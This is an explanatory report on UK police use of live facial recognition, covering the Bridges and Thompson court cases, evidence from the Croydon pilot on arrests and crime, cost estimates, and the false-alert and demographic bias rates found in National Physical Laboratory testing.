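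The camera code deals with facial recognition more directly but has less force. Under the version in force in 2020, any police use already had to be clearly justified, and a person had to be involved before a decision went against anyone. The Court of Appeal suggested that the Home Secretary could add material on watchlists and locations. The government's revised code took effect in January 2022. It says that chief officers should publish who may be on a watchlist and how they decide when and where to deploy. The College of Policing issued national guidance on LFR two months later.

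### When a police policy counts as law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies in the UK through the Human Rights Act, protects private life. An officer who simply photographs someone in a public place does not interfere with that right. The High Court held in 2019 that live facial recognition does, because the software extracts data unique to the person, even if it keeps the data only for a moment. The police must therefore justify the interference by showing that it is "in accordance with the law" and that it is necessary and proportionate. If it is not in accordance with the law, a court need not consider whether it is necessary and proportionate.

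To be in accordance with the law, a power must have some basis in domestic law, and the rules on its use must be public and comprehensible. The rules must also be foreseeable, and they can't leave officers so much discretion that the scope of the power depends on "the will of those who apply it".

These rules do not have to be in an Act of Parliament. A force's own published policy can count as law for this purpose, as long as there are effective ways of enforcing it. Campaigners who say there is no law on LFR mean that there is no Act, while ministers who say there is one mean law in this wider sense, so both can be right.

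Holgate and Farbey used two cases about stop and search to explain when police have too much discretion. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the UK over a terrorism power that allowed an officer to stop people on a hunch, without suspecting them of anything. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to search for knives and other weapons. To use that power, police needed a reasonable belief, supported by evidence, that the searches were necessary, and they had to record their grounds and limit the searches to a defined area and period.

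### Bridges: who and where

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought the first case, with Liberty's support, to challenge two deployments in the city. On 21 December 2017 he passed within about ten feet of an LFR van on Queen Street, a busy shopping area. The watchlists held 919 people, including, in effect, everyone the force suspected of a crime. The system raised ten alerts, two of them false, and officers made two arrests. On 27 March 2018 he joined a protest outside a defence industry exhibition, where the cameras correctly picked out a woman who had made a false bomb report the year before. The force could not check whether its system had scanned Mr Bridges on either day, so it accepted that the system had.

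The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019. He appealed on five grounds and won on three, the most important being that the force's use of LFR was not in accordance with the law.

The Court of Appeal placed LFR between two police practices that courts had already considered: keeping notes and photographs of people at public protests, and keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. The judges thought LFR more intrusive than ordinary photography or CCTV because it was new and automated, and took sensitive data from large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police. They also accepted that the more intrusive a power is, the more precise its rules must be.

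South Wales Police's documents were not precise enough. One allowed watchlists to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which the judges said could cover anyone of interest to the police. Another left this category out. The force's operating procedure covered the size of the watchlist and the quality of the images, but not who could be on it. On location, the force offered little more than a statement that it had deployed the technology at "all event types", from concerts and sports events to indoor arenas. The judges pointed out that this was a description of past deployments and did not limit where officers could deploy it.

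The judges cited, as an example of a missing limit, a rule that officers must have reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist will be at the location. The Home Office announced a looser test in November 2026, which is that officers believe wanted people "could" be present.

The judges approved of the system's immediate deletion of data on people who did not match. They called this crucial and said that the rules should require it rather than merely describe it.

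### Why Bridges lost on proportionality

Having found that the use was not in accordance with the law, the judges did not have to decide whether it was proportionate, but they did so because they had heard full argument. Mr Bridges did not dispute that the police had an important aim. He argued that the High Court had struck the wrong balance by weighing only the effect on him, when it should have counted everyone the cameras scanned.

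The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because he had framed his claim around two particular deployments and their effect on him. The judges also thought the effect on every other passer-by in his position was just as negligible, and that a negligible effect did not carry more weight just because many people experienced it.

This is awkward for critics of LFR, whose argument relies heavily on the number of innocent people it scans. But the judges accepted that when someone challenges a general measure, such as a policy or an Act, it may be right to weigh the effect on everyone. Mr Thompson and Ms Carlo challenged a policy but chose not to argue proportionality, so the High Court did not have to consider this in 2026. The Met's own policy goes further than the Court of Appeal did, because it requires authorising officers to treat a deployment as less likely to be proportionate the more people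 it affects.

### The paperwork and the equality duty

Mr Bridges also won on the force's data protection impact assessment. This followed from his first victory, because the force had assumed in the assessment that its use of LFR would comply with Article 8, and the judges had just found that it did not. The force had therefore failed to assess the risks properly, or to say how it would deal with them. But the assessment was not as poor as Mr Bridges claimed, since the force had recognised that people might find LFR intrusive and had explained how it would respect Article 8.

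He lost on a separate complaint that the High Court should have ruled on the force's policy document for sensitive data. Both deployments took place before the 2018 Act came into force. The Information Commissioner thought the document just about adequate, and the force had since revised it.

His win on the public sector equality duty has probably mattered more in practice. He claimed only that South Wales Police had never properly tried to find out whether the software was biased, and the judges agreed. The duty is about process, so a force can break it even if its software turns out to be fair.

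In its defence, the force relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. The officer found that 98.5% of the people in the false alerts were "white north European", as were 98% of those in the correct ones, and he saw no sign of bias. The judges said that he had the wrong statistics, because he did not know who had walked past without triggering an alert. If 99.5% of the crowd had been white, the other 0.5% would have accounted for 1.5% of the false alerts, about three times their share. If 95% had been white, the other 5% would have been under-represented in the false alerts. The system deletes the data on people who do not trigger an alert, so a force has to test its software separately.

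The manufacturer would not release details of the faces used to train the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable but said it did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty. They added that having an officer check each alert was not enough, because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers. They hoped that every force planning to use LFR would do everything reasonable to ensure its software had no racial or gender bias.

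The judges declared that the force had acted unlawfully. They did not award damages or ban LFR, because both sides had agreed that a declaration was enough. Holgate and Farbey later wrote that the Court of Appeal had found no violation of Mr Bridges's Article 8 rights. They can only have meant proportionality, because an interference that is not in accordance with the law itself breaches Article 8.

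### The stop at London Bridge

Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black man, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that works with young people in parts of London affected by youth violence. In February 2024, police stopped him on his way home from a shift after the Met's system mistook him for his brother. The brother was wanted on a warrant for breaching bail and was suspected of causing grievous bodily harm to Mr Thompson.

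Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, published on the day of the 2026 judgment, says that officers threatened him with arrest, inspected him for scars and tattoos, and kept him there although he had shown several identity documents. It says the stop lasted over 20 minutes, while the group's earlier statement, *Met police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*, said almost 30. Holgate and Farbey gave no length and mentioned one document, the passport picture on his phone.

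Ms Carlo saw the stop. She told the court that she avoids protests and other events where the police use LFR, and that this was why she stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's coronation.

The two claimants began their case in May 2024 by challenging the policy under which the Met had stopped Mr Thompson. The Met had decided in March to review that policy, and it accepted that parts of it were not clearly expressed. When its replacement took effect in September, the claimants amended their case to challenge the new policy instead. They withdrew their claims about the old one under a settlement in which the Met paid Mr Thompson, so no court has ruled on whether the police acted lawfully when they stopped him.

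Big Brother Watch credits the case with narrowing the Met's watchlists. It says the new policy removed broad categories such as "victims" and "associates" of other people on the list. However, the Met can still list some victims of serious crime.

### Why the High Court upheld the Met's policy

By the hearing in January 2026, the case had become quite narrow. The claimants argued that the Met's policy left officers too much discretion, above all over where to use LFR in crime hotspots, but not that LFR was unlawful in principle. They relied on Article 8 and on Articles 10 and 11, which protect free expression and peaceful assembly. Any restriction on those two freedoms must be "prescribed by law", and both sides agreed that this raised the same issue as "in accordance with the law" in Article 8.

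Holgate and Farbey held that a broad discretion is unlawful if it allows arbitrary decisions, such as those an official makes out of whim or malice, but not merely because it is broad. This was a hard test for the claimants to meet, because the Met's policy has detailed rules on why and where a deployment can take place and who can be on the watchlist, and a deployment has to satisfy all of them.

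The claimants tried to show that the rules on location excluded very little. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated how much of London could count as a crime hotspot or an access route to one. The Met replied with its own figures, and Utley then revised his estimate.

| Estimate | In a crime hotspot | With access routes | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
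| Professor Utley, first estimate | 47% | 85% | The whole Metropolitan Police District |
| The Met | 25%, or 7.6% counting only places where cameras could stand | Not given | London as a whole |
| Professor Utley, revised | 52% | 62% | Roads, tracks, paths and roadsides |

Part of the gap may come from the definition, which covers areas in the top quarter for either their crime rate or how fast crime is rising. Together these could make up anywhere from 25% to 50% of London, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The Met's 7.6% is also less reassuring than it looks, because it is a share of all land, including the Thames and back gardens, and the share of streets matters more to someone walking through London.

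The judges refused to admit Professor Utley's evidence because they saw no inherent link between the size of the area a policy covers and whether the policy is lawful or arbitrary. A policy covering most of London could therefore be lawful. I think this describes the legal test correctly, but it also means that a policy can pass the test and still permit a great deal of surveillance.

The claimants also argued that the Met could pick almost any crowded place. The Met answered that it chose places based on crime, not on how busy they were. Cameras scanned about 97 faces a minute at a deployment at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush, and about 9 a minute at Thornton Heath. Both were crime hotspots, while Tower Bridge and the Tate Modern gallery were not.

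The claimants also complained that the Met could identify hotspots partly from "operational experience", which they called too subjective. The judges thought the phrase meant the knowledge of the force as a whole, not one officer's instinct. In any case, that experience had to show that crime in the area met the top-quarter test.

The claimants' main argument was that nothing required the people on a watchlist to have a connection to the place, so the Met could look in north-east London for someone who lived and offended in the south-west. The judges replied that many suspects did have a connection, because their offence had to be of a type authorised for that hotspot. The Met accepted that there was none for suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, or offenders under public protection arrangements. The judges did not see this as a problem, reasoning that if the cameras were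 already looking for some people, adding others to the list meant "no more or less intrusion" on the rights of innocent people.

That is true of the scan itself, but not of false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory found in its test that longer watchlists produce more false matches, and the Met's watchlists averaged more than 15,000 names between September 2024 and May 2025. Each added name slightly increases the chance that an innocent person will be stopped, as Mr Thompson was.

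The judges also relied on the policy's rules on proportionality. They found these rules practical, rejecting the claimants' argument that they merely restated the law, because they require officers to take particular care near places such as clinics, schools and places of worship, and to refuse a deployment if a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. Officers must also consider whether LFR would deter people from joining a protest, which the judges considered an effective safeguard for the rights in Articles 10 and 11. The Met can still use LFR at protests, though the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, thought that the police should need a higher justification to do so.

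The Commission also asked the judges to treat LFR as more intrusive than the Court of Appeal had in 2020. They declined because they saw no evidence of a significant change in the technology or anything else material. The scale had grown, though. South Wales Police scanned around 500,000 faces in its 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, while the Met scanned 1.7 million in eight months from September 2024. But after the Court of Appeal's remark about multiplication, greater numbers alone were unlikely to persuade the High Court.

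The claimants suggested that the Met might use LFR disproportionately in areas where many people from ethnic minorities live. The judges said this was "no more than faintly asserted" and thinly argued. But they accepted that the policy could be arbitrary and fail the legal test if its effect was to discriminate against part of the community. The claimants did not rely on the public sector equality duty, on which Mr Bridges had won. A later claimant with good evidence on where the Met deploys LFR could therefore raise discrimination again.

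### What the judges left undecided

William Page, who teaches law at the University of Birmingham, discussed the judgment on the legal blog Inforrm in May 2026. He mainly criticised how the claimants had framed their case. Because they asked only whether the policy was clear and foreseeable, the judges did not decide whether the Met's use of LFR was necessary, or whether any particular deployment was proportionate. He called the claimants' failure to develop the discrimination argument a missed opportunity.

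He also pointed to evidence that the Met had reused its watchlists. Some of its deployments in 2023 and 2024 had watchlists of exactly the same size. Each list had more than 10,000 names, and Holgate and Farbey agreed that the match was hard to explain as coincidence. If the Met used one list in different parts of London, it is hard to see how it could have chosen the names for each place. But the judges reached no conclusion on this argument, which the claimants had not prepared properly and which concerned how officers applied the policy rather than whether the policy was lawful.

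The judges declined to consider permanent cameras as well, calling the possible consequences speculation. The Met had been using fixed cameras in Croydon for three months at the time of the hearing. Inforrm argues that the policy was written mainly for mobile deployments and needs amending if the police are to build permanent systems. The Met's plans for the West End make the need for changes more pressing.

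The judges did not rule on any force other than the Met. At least 14 others have used LFR, and each needs a policy with adequate rules on whom police can look for and where they can use it. The judgment gives some support to forces whose policies resemble the Met's, but no court has said that every force's policy does.

On the day of the judgment, Ms Carlo said that she and Mr Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. The judgment stands for now, and it is unclear whether the claimants have since obtained the permission they would need to appeal.

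### If it is lawful, why pass a law?

Ministers say that the police already have a legal basis for LFR and that the country needs a new law. These positions are compatible, because judges decide only whether the police have stayed within the law. Holgate and Farbey stressed that they were not judging the merits of LFR. They noted, for example, that the Met could have opened less of London to the cameras by defining a hotspot as an area in the top tenth for crime instead of the top quarter. They treated this as a policy decision for the Met. I think elected politicians should decide how much of a city the police may scan, and this is the best reason for legislating.

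Ministers also want consistency. Each force now has to write its own rules, which campaigners can challenge one force at a time. The Court of Appeal thought in 2020 that consistent local policies might be prudent, but it suggested achieving this through the camera code, so consistency does not require a new Act. The need for enforcement is a better argument for an Act, since only Parliament can give a regulator the power to make forces comply.

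The ICO (2020) welcomed the Bridges judgment and said that for people to have confidence in the police "there needs to be a clear legal framework". The combination of general statutes, a code, national guidance and up to 43 local policies is hard for most people to follow, even if a court can work out what it requires.

The main argument against legislating is that an Act would be less flexible than police policy. In 2019 the High Court thought it "neither necessary nor practical" for legislation to define exactly when the police could use LFR, including which offences should put someone on a watchlist. The Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's decision but agreed that the law does not have to answer every question in advance. A force can also change a policy much faster than Parliament can change an Act. The Met, for example, replaced its policy within six months of deciding to review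 it. But the police can loosen a policy just as quickly, which is a reason not to let them set the main limits.

A permissive Act could leave people like Mr Bridges with less legal protection than they have now, because judges can declare a police policy unlawful, as they did in 2020, but cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. If they find that an Act breaches Convention rights, they can make a declaration of incompatibility, and Parliament then decides whether to change the Act. Big Brother Watch wants a law that confines LFR to the most serious cases.

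The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police officers had too much discretion over LFR, even though the force already needed a proper law enforcement purpose and had to show that LFR was necessary. A vague Act would not solve that problem. If Parliament requires only that LFR be "intelligence-led and proportionate", each police force will still decide who can be on a watchlist and where the cameras can go, unless the Act or the code specifies this.

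## Does it help police catch offenders or cut crime?

LFR helps the police catch wanted people. In London it led to about 1,500 arrests in the first nine and a half months of 2026. There is no good evidence yet that it reduces crime. The Met and the Home Office point to a fall in crime during the Croydon pilot, but the published figures can't show whether the cameras caused it.

### What happened in Croydon

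The Met used fifteen cameras for the pilot, placed at either end of the shopping street North End, according to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026). In 24 deployments over six months, the cameras scanned more than 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests.

Of those arrests, 37 were for breaching court-imposed conditions. The Metropolitan Police also said 61% of the offences linked to the arrests had taken place in Croydon. In the first three months, a third of the people arrested were suspected of violence against women and girls, such as strangulation or sexual assault. Others were wanted for burglary, carrying weapons or recall to prison. One woman had been at large for more than 20 years after missing a court hearing about an assault in 2004.

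In January the Met said crime had fallen by 12% in Fairfield ward, which includes part of the town centre. At the end of the pilot it said crime "in the area" was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls were down by 21%, the largest fall of any category. The Home Office repeated the later figures when it announced the new law in November. The Met gave only percentages, not numbers of crimes, and did not define "the area" in the later release.

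### Why the fall in crime proves little

Comparing the pilot with the same months a year earlier accounts for the seasons, but not for other changes over the year. Crime may have been falling across London, or the police may have increased other work in Croydon. The Met seems to accept this, as Lawyer Monthly reported the force as saying that wider policing activity and seasonal patterns can affect crime trends. The force also chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and crime often falls without intervention in places chosen when it is unusually high.

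The Met also used live facial recognition in Croydon in the year before the pilot. It said in January 2026 that LFR had led to 249 arrests there since the start of 2024. Just over 100 came from the pilot, so earlier van deployments must have produced nearly 150. The Met was therefore probably comparing fixed cameras with occasional vans, and the result is weak evidence of what happens when a town gets LFR for the first time.

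Chance could also explain part of the 21% fall. Suppose the police recorded 100 offences in the earlier period and 79 in the later one. Totals of that size often differ by a dozen or so by chance, so a fall of 21 would be suggestive at best. If the totals were in the thousands, chance would be a poor explanation. The fall is also weaker evidence because the Met highlighted the category with the biggest fall, and some category will usually do much better than average.

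LFR could cut crime in two ways. The police might lock up people who would otherwise have kept offending, which could noticeably reduce shoplifting if a few prolific thieves do much of it. Or offenders might stay away from places with cameras. Deterrence seems doubtful in Croydon, where the cameras were on only about 2% of the time. Wanted people have also kept turning up there. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every deployment that year, lists 18 more deployments at North End between April and mid-October. They led to 149 arrests, about eight per deployment, compared with seven during the pilot.

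### What a better test would look like

The simplest improvement would be to compare Croydon with a similar town centre that doesn't use facial recognition. If crime fell by 8% there and by 10.5% in Croydon, the cameras could be responsible for about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall at most. Several comparison areas would be better than one, because any town can have an unusual year. Researchers would also need to check the streets just outside the cameras' range, in case crime had moved there.

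Even then, the police might have put the cameras in places where they already expected crime to fall, or sent extra officers at the same time. The Met could deal with both problems by drawing lots to decide which weeks each eligible hotspot got cameras and officers, officers without cameras, or ordinary policing. Comparing the first two would show what the cameras added. The Met carried out 109 deployments in the first four months of 2026, more than six a week, so it could run a randomised trial like this largely by changing how it picks the dates and places.

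The trial could still understate the benefit. Someone arrested in Croydon may have been stealing all over south London, so the arrest would also reduce crime in the comparison areas. Researchers could partly correct for this by using larger areas or by tracking offending by the people arrested.

The Met's published Croydon results don't include a comparison area or a randomised schedule. The Met promised Statewatch a fuller account, which is due in the force's delayed annual report.

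Earlier British trials didn't provide much better evidence. Yeung and Li (2025), in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, examined how European police forces had tested LFR on the street. The Met ran ten operational trials between 2016 and 2019, looking for people it actually wanted to arrest. According to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*, Yeung and Li thought it misleading to call these operations trials, because they resembled ordinary policing and had real consequences for the people arrested. Computer Weekly reported that they also criticised the lack of concrete evidence for the claim that LFR would make London safer. South Wales Police brought in independent evaluators from Cardiff University, but they were "unable to quantify what, if any, impact the technology had on crime prevention".

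The most recent academic assessment is a University of Cambridge study of Essex Police. It found no noticeable impact on crime during or after deployments, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026). This is evidence against a large effect on crime, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The deployments led to only 48 arrests during the study period, August 2024 to February 2025, and so few would be unlikely to show up in a whole county's crime figures.

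### How many arrests in London?

The evidence on arrests is much firmer, although some of the published totals conflict. Statewatch reported 44 London arrests for early 2026, but the figure should almost certainly have been 444. The Met's log shows 444 arrests from 1,700,390 faces scanned by 17 April, and 505 arrests from 1.94 million faces by the end of the month.

The Met's figure of more than 3,000 arrests in two years is closer to the truth, but it seems to cover nearly three years. The force made more than 1,700 LFR arrests between the start of 2024 and mid-January 2026. Its log lists 1,496 between 6 January and 16 October 2026, which brings the total to about 3,200. The total for the two years to mid-October 2026 was probably around 2,700.

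The pilot's arrest figures also don't match, though the gap is smaller. The Met's two press releases imply about 70 arrests in Croydon from January to March, while its log lists 89 at North End. Some of the 89 may have come from cameras on vans, which the log does not distinguish from fixed cameras.

Big Brother Watch has argued that LFR arrests are a tiny part of police work. When the Met passed 1,000 of them, the group said they made up 0.15% of all arrests in London over the same period, according to Biometric Update's *London police mark 1000 arrests through live facial recognition*. The true share is probably several times higher, though still small. A share of 0.15% would mean more than 650,000 arrests in London in under two years, while police in all of England and Wales make roughly 700,000 a year.

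### Faces scanned per arrest

Critics often compare the number of arrests with the number of people scanned. Statewatch quotes Guardian figures for Essex that include 117 arrests in 2024 and 2025. The local radio station This is The Coast reports the Cambridge study's figures for a shorter period. Essex police paused deployments in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, and Biometric Update's *Essex police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* covers the 22 deployments after they resumed. Liang (2026) gives the railway figures in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

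| Where and when | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 962 | At least 3,100 |
| London, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | 4.65 million | 1,496 | 3,100 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 |
| Essex, August 2024 to February 2025 | 1.3 million | 48 | 27,000 |
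| Essex, 22 deployments after the pause | 353,000 | 57 | 6,200 |
| London railway stations, 2026 trial | More than 500,000 | None directly from LFR | Not applicable |

The ratio is roughly the number of people the police scan for each person they arrest. It does not measure accuracy, since even a perfectly accurate system would have a high ratio if few wanted people walked past.

The number of faces scanned per arrest also depends heavily on how busy the street is. On 20 January 2026 the Met scanned 4,365 faces on Kilburn High Road in just over four hours and made seven arrests, or about 600 faces per arrest. On 28 February it made seven arrests in about the same time at North End in Croydon, but scanned 41,392 faces, or about 5,900 per arrest. Both deployments used officers' time equally well.

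The number of arrests also depends on the watchlist and the software. The Met's lists in 2026 had about 15,000 to 19,000 people on them, and a force that looks only for the most serious offenders will make fewer arrests from the same crowd. In Essex, the system the Cambridge researchers tested recognised just over half of the people on the watchlist who passed it. A high ratio of faces scanned to arrests can therefore mean that the police were selective or that the system missed people.

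Croydon's results may be a poor guide to the West End, where the Met plans to install its next fixed cameras. Between February and September 2026 the force carried out 13 deployments at Oxford Circus, Leicester Square and Tottenham Court Road. They scanned about 463,000 faces, almost as many as the whole Croydon pilot, but led to 42 arrests, compared with 173 in Croydon. That is one arrest for every 11,000 faces, or one every hour and 40 minutes. The arrest rate was higher at Marble Arch, at the western end of Oxford Street, with 25 arrests from about 109,000 faces. The police can probably raise the West End rate by choosing their sites carefully, but the area draws millions of shoppers and tourists who are unlikely to be on a list of London suspects.

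### What the arrests were for

Most of the people arrested were already wanted. Of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, 549 were of people wanted by the courts and 347 of people wanted by the Met, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. It lists another 85 in a third group, which brings the total to 981, so some people probably belong in more than one group. Over a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls.

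A more detailed breakdown is hard to find. The Metropolitan Police said in reply to a freedom of information request that it did not record the type of crime in its deployment logs. Press reports give some idea of the mix. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes simultaneous deployments in Victoria and Tottenham that led to six arrests, for offences including threats to kill, breaching a court order and possessing a lock knife. These offences are serious, but official announcements feature graver ones, such as rape and kidnapping.

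Many LFR arrests lead to further action. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using Live Facial Recognition* reports that the force had charged or cautioned 773 people when it passed 1,000 LFR arrests. The number was more than 1,000 when it passed 1,400 arrests, and in Croydon it was 193 out of 249. These proportions are between 70% and 80%, but it isn't clear how many of the charges resulted from the arrests, because people wanted for missing a court date have usually been charged already.

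The Met has published individual sentences but no total for convictions. The camera alerts in Croydon led to prison terms of 18 months for a man who had broken the conditions of his electronic tag, six months for a registered sex offender who had breached his conditions, and four months for a man who had failed to report to a police station. In a case from Woolwich, a man wanted for over a year for aggravated burglary received a suspended sentence. The force chooses its best cases for publicity, so they don't show how many alerts end in conviction.

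### The Notting Hill Carnival

The Home Office chose an example from the 2026 carnival, where police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7, or about 8%. The Metropolitan Police reported that officers at the 2025 carnival stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found 3, or 10%, in breach of their conditions.

The department left out stronger figures from the 2026 carnival. According to the Met's log, LFR led to 129 arrests there over two days, from about 293,000 faces. That was more than twice the previous year's 61 arrests, and the rate of one arrest for about every 2,300 faces was higher than Croydon's.

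According to the log, many of the people officers checked turned out to have done nothing wrong. The cameras raised 221 alerts, and more than 90 did not lead to an arrest. The 79 sex offenders whom officers stopped and let go would account for most of those.

Such checks sometimes matter a great deal. In January 2025, an LFR van in south London picked out a 73-year-old registered sex offender, and officers found him with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. According to the Metropolitan Police, he was later sentenced to two years in prison. He was not wanted at the time, so he would not have been on a watchlist limited to wanted people. Judging the checks as a whole requires knowing how often police find breaches on their routine visits to sex offenders. If the rate is similar to that of the LFR checks, the cameras are mainly a cheap way to carry out more checks. If the rate on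 routine visits is much higher, officers might do better to spend their time on those.

### What an arrest costs

Neither the Met nor the Home Office has published a cost per arrest. Liang reports that the British Transport Police trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. That result was unusually poor, since at the Met's average rate, scanning the same half a million faces would have led to about 160 arrests.

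If one of the new £275,000 vans lasts five years and goes out 100 times a year, it costs £550 per deployment. Ten officers working six hours each at £50 an hour would add £3,000. The Met averaged 4.6 arrests per deployment in the first four months of 2026, so each arrest would cost about £770. At the arrest rate of the 13 West End deployments, it would cost about £1,100. These figures rest on guesses about the van's use and staffing, and they leave out software, planning and the cost of dealing with people after their arrest. But they suggest that officers' time costs far more than the van, so forces would save more by using fewer officers than by buying cheaper equipment.

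Fixed cameras may help police locate wanted people faster than cameras on vans do. The Met says they cut the average time by more than half in Croydon. It also says that live facial recognition (LFR) is much quicker than methods such as door-to-door enquiries. That is plausible, but figures would make it more convincing.

Some of the people arrested would have been caught anyway, perhaps at home or the next time an officer stopped them, so each additional arrest costs more than £770. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Green politician Garbett (2026) argued that without better figures from the Met it is "impossible to prove" that LFR does more for public safety than policing without it. She wants the Met to stop using LFR immediately, but her point about the figures holds even for people who want it to continue. The Met could start by publishing how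 long people on its watchlists had been wanted, and whether it finds them sooner in boroughs where it uses LFR often than in those where it rarely does.

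## How often does it pick out the wrong person, and who is affected?

Live facial recognition now rarely flags the wrong person in London. In the year to September 2025, the Met counted ten false alerts from more than three million faces, though eight of the ten people flagged were Black. Searches of stored images have a worse record. In test results that the Home Office released in December 2025, the software behind the Police National Database wrongly returned Black and Asian people far more often than white people. Police were still using it in November 2026.

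### Two error figures

The false alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. It measures how likely the system is to mistake a passer-by for someone on the watchlist. An officer looking at an alert needs a different figure, the share of all alerts that are false.

South Wales Police's early deployments show that most of a system's alerts can be false even when it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of the faces it scans. In the officer's review that the force relied on in the Bridges case, 208 of 290 alerts were false, or 72%. The force scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, so if the review covered every deployment, about one face in 2,400 (0.04%) led to a false alert. The review may not have covered them all, but even if it covered only a tenth of those faces, the rate would have been 0.4%.

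The figures differ because hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist. Only 82 of the alerts were correct, so even a tiny error rate among everyone else produced more false alerts than correct ones. The share of alerts that are false can also rise without any change in the software if a force moves its cameras to a street where fewer wanted people walk.

South West Londoner, a local news site, reports that the share of alerts in London that were false, which it calls the "rate of false alerts", fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure may rest on very few cases, since seven false alerts out of eight would give 87.5%. Even so, the later results are much better than the early ones in South Wales.

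| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales, 2017 and 2018 | About 500,000 | 208 | About 1 in 2,400 | 72% |
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 10 | About 1 in 300,000 | 0.56% (2025) |
| Croydon pilot | More than 470,000 | 1 | About 1 in 470,000 | At most 0.6%, judging by 173 arrests |
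| Essex, 22 deployments after the pause | 353,000 | None reported | None reported | None of 173 |

The College of Policing suggests the false alert rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most deployments. That is a very loose limit. At that rate, the three million faces the Met scanned would have produced 3,000 false alerts, about three for every arrest.

### Ten false alerts in London

The Met arrested none of the ten people its system wrongly flagged, the BBC reported. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. These are still the force's latest annual figures. The Met reported one false alert in the Croydon pilot that followed, but Statewatch could not verify this.

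Even with only ten cases, chance is an unlikely explanation for the racial imbalance. About 13.5% of Londoners described themselves as Black in the 2021 census. The share may be higher at the Met's hotspots, but even if 40% of the people who passed the cameras were Black, a system that treated everyone alike would pick out eight or more Black people in ten cases only about once in 80 times.

Ten cases are too few to show how large the imbalance is. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of Black people among false alerts runs from about 44% to 97%. The ten cases also can't show the cause, since the software, the watchlist and the choice of locations could all contribute. To separate these, the Met would need at least an estimate of the racial mix of the people who walked past the cameras, which the Court of Appeal found was missing in South Wales.

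The number of false alerts will also grow with the number of scans. At a rate of one false alert per 300,000 scans, cameras in the West End that scanned 200,000 faces a day would wrongly flag about 240 people a year.

### Testing with volunteers

The National Physical Laboratory has tested police software with 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. In the summer of 2022, the volunteers walked through the recognition zone at five real deployments in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each, for a total of nearly 4,000 walks. The laboratory can replay the video through any system. It puts the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist to see how many of them the software recognises, then removes the photographs to see how many it mistakes for someone still on the list.

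The rest of the watchlist is about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. No force uses a list that long, but a longer list produces more errors to study. The laboratory divides the false alert rate by ten to estimate the rate for a list of 18,000.

It first tested the NEC software used by the Met and South Wales Police on the recordings, and published the results in 2023. Computer Weekly reported that with a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000, one person in 6,000 would trigger a false alert. According to the trade publication ID Tech Wire, Black people were significantly more likely to trigger a false alert at thresholds of 0.58 and below, while the test produced one false alert at 0.62 and none at 0.64. The publication concluded that a threshold of 0.64 eliminated the possibility of demographic bias.

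That went too far, because the laboratory test produced no false alerts at 0.64 and so had none to compare between groups. The Met has used that setting since July 2024 and had ten false alerts in the following year, eight of them on Black people.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) is the newest test, and covers the software that Essex Police use. This software's thresholds are on a different scale, and some forces have used a threshold of 55. At that setting, it recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 18,000 people, it would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 5,700. The false alert rates in the table are for the full watchlist of 180,000.

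| Group | False alerts at 45 | False alerts at 50 | False alerts at 55 | Correctly recognised at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.20% | 0.52% | 0.17% | 89% |
| Asian | 0.71% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 91% |
| Black | 3.52% | 1.71% | 0.54% | 91% |
| White | 0.12% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Women | 1.68% | 0.79% | 0.25% | 88% |
| Men | 0.71% | 0.25% | 0.10% | 90% |
| Black women | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% | 88% |
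| Aged 21 to 29 | 3.23% | 1.77% | 0.73% | 88% |
| Aged 42 and over | 0.20% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The laboratory judged the software equitable at 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts, and they came from three people: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. With so few errors, even a large difference between groups can be statistically insignificant.

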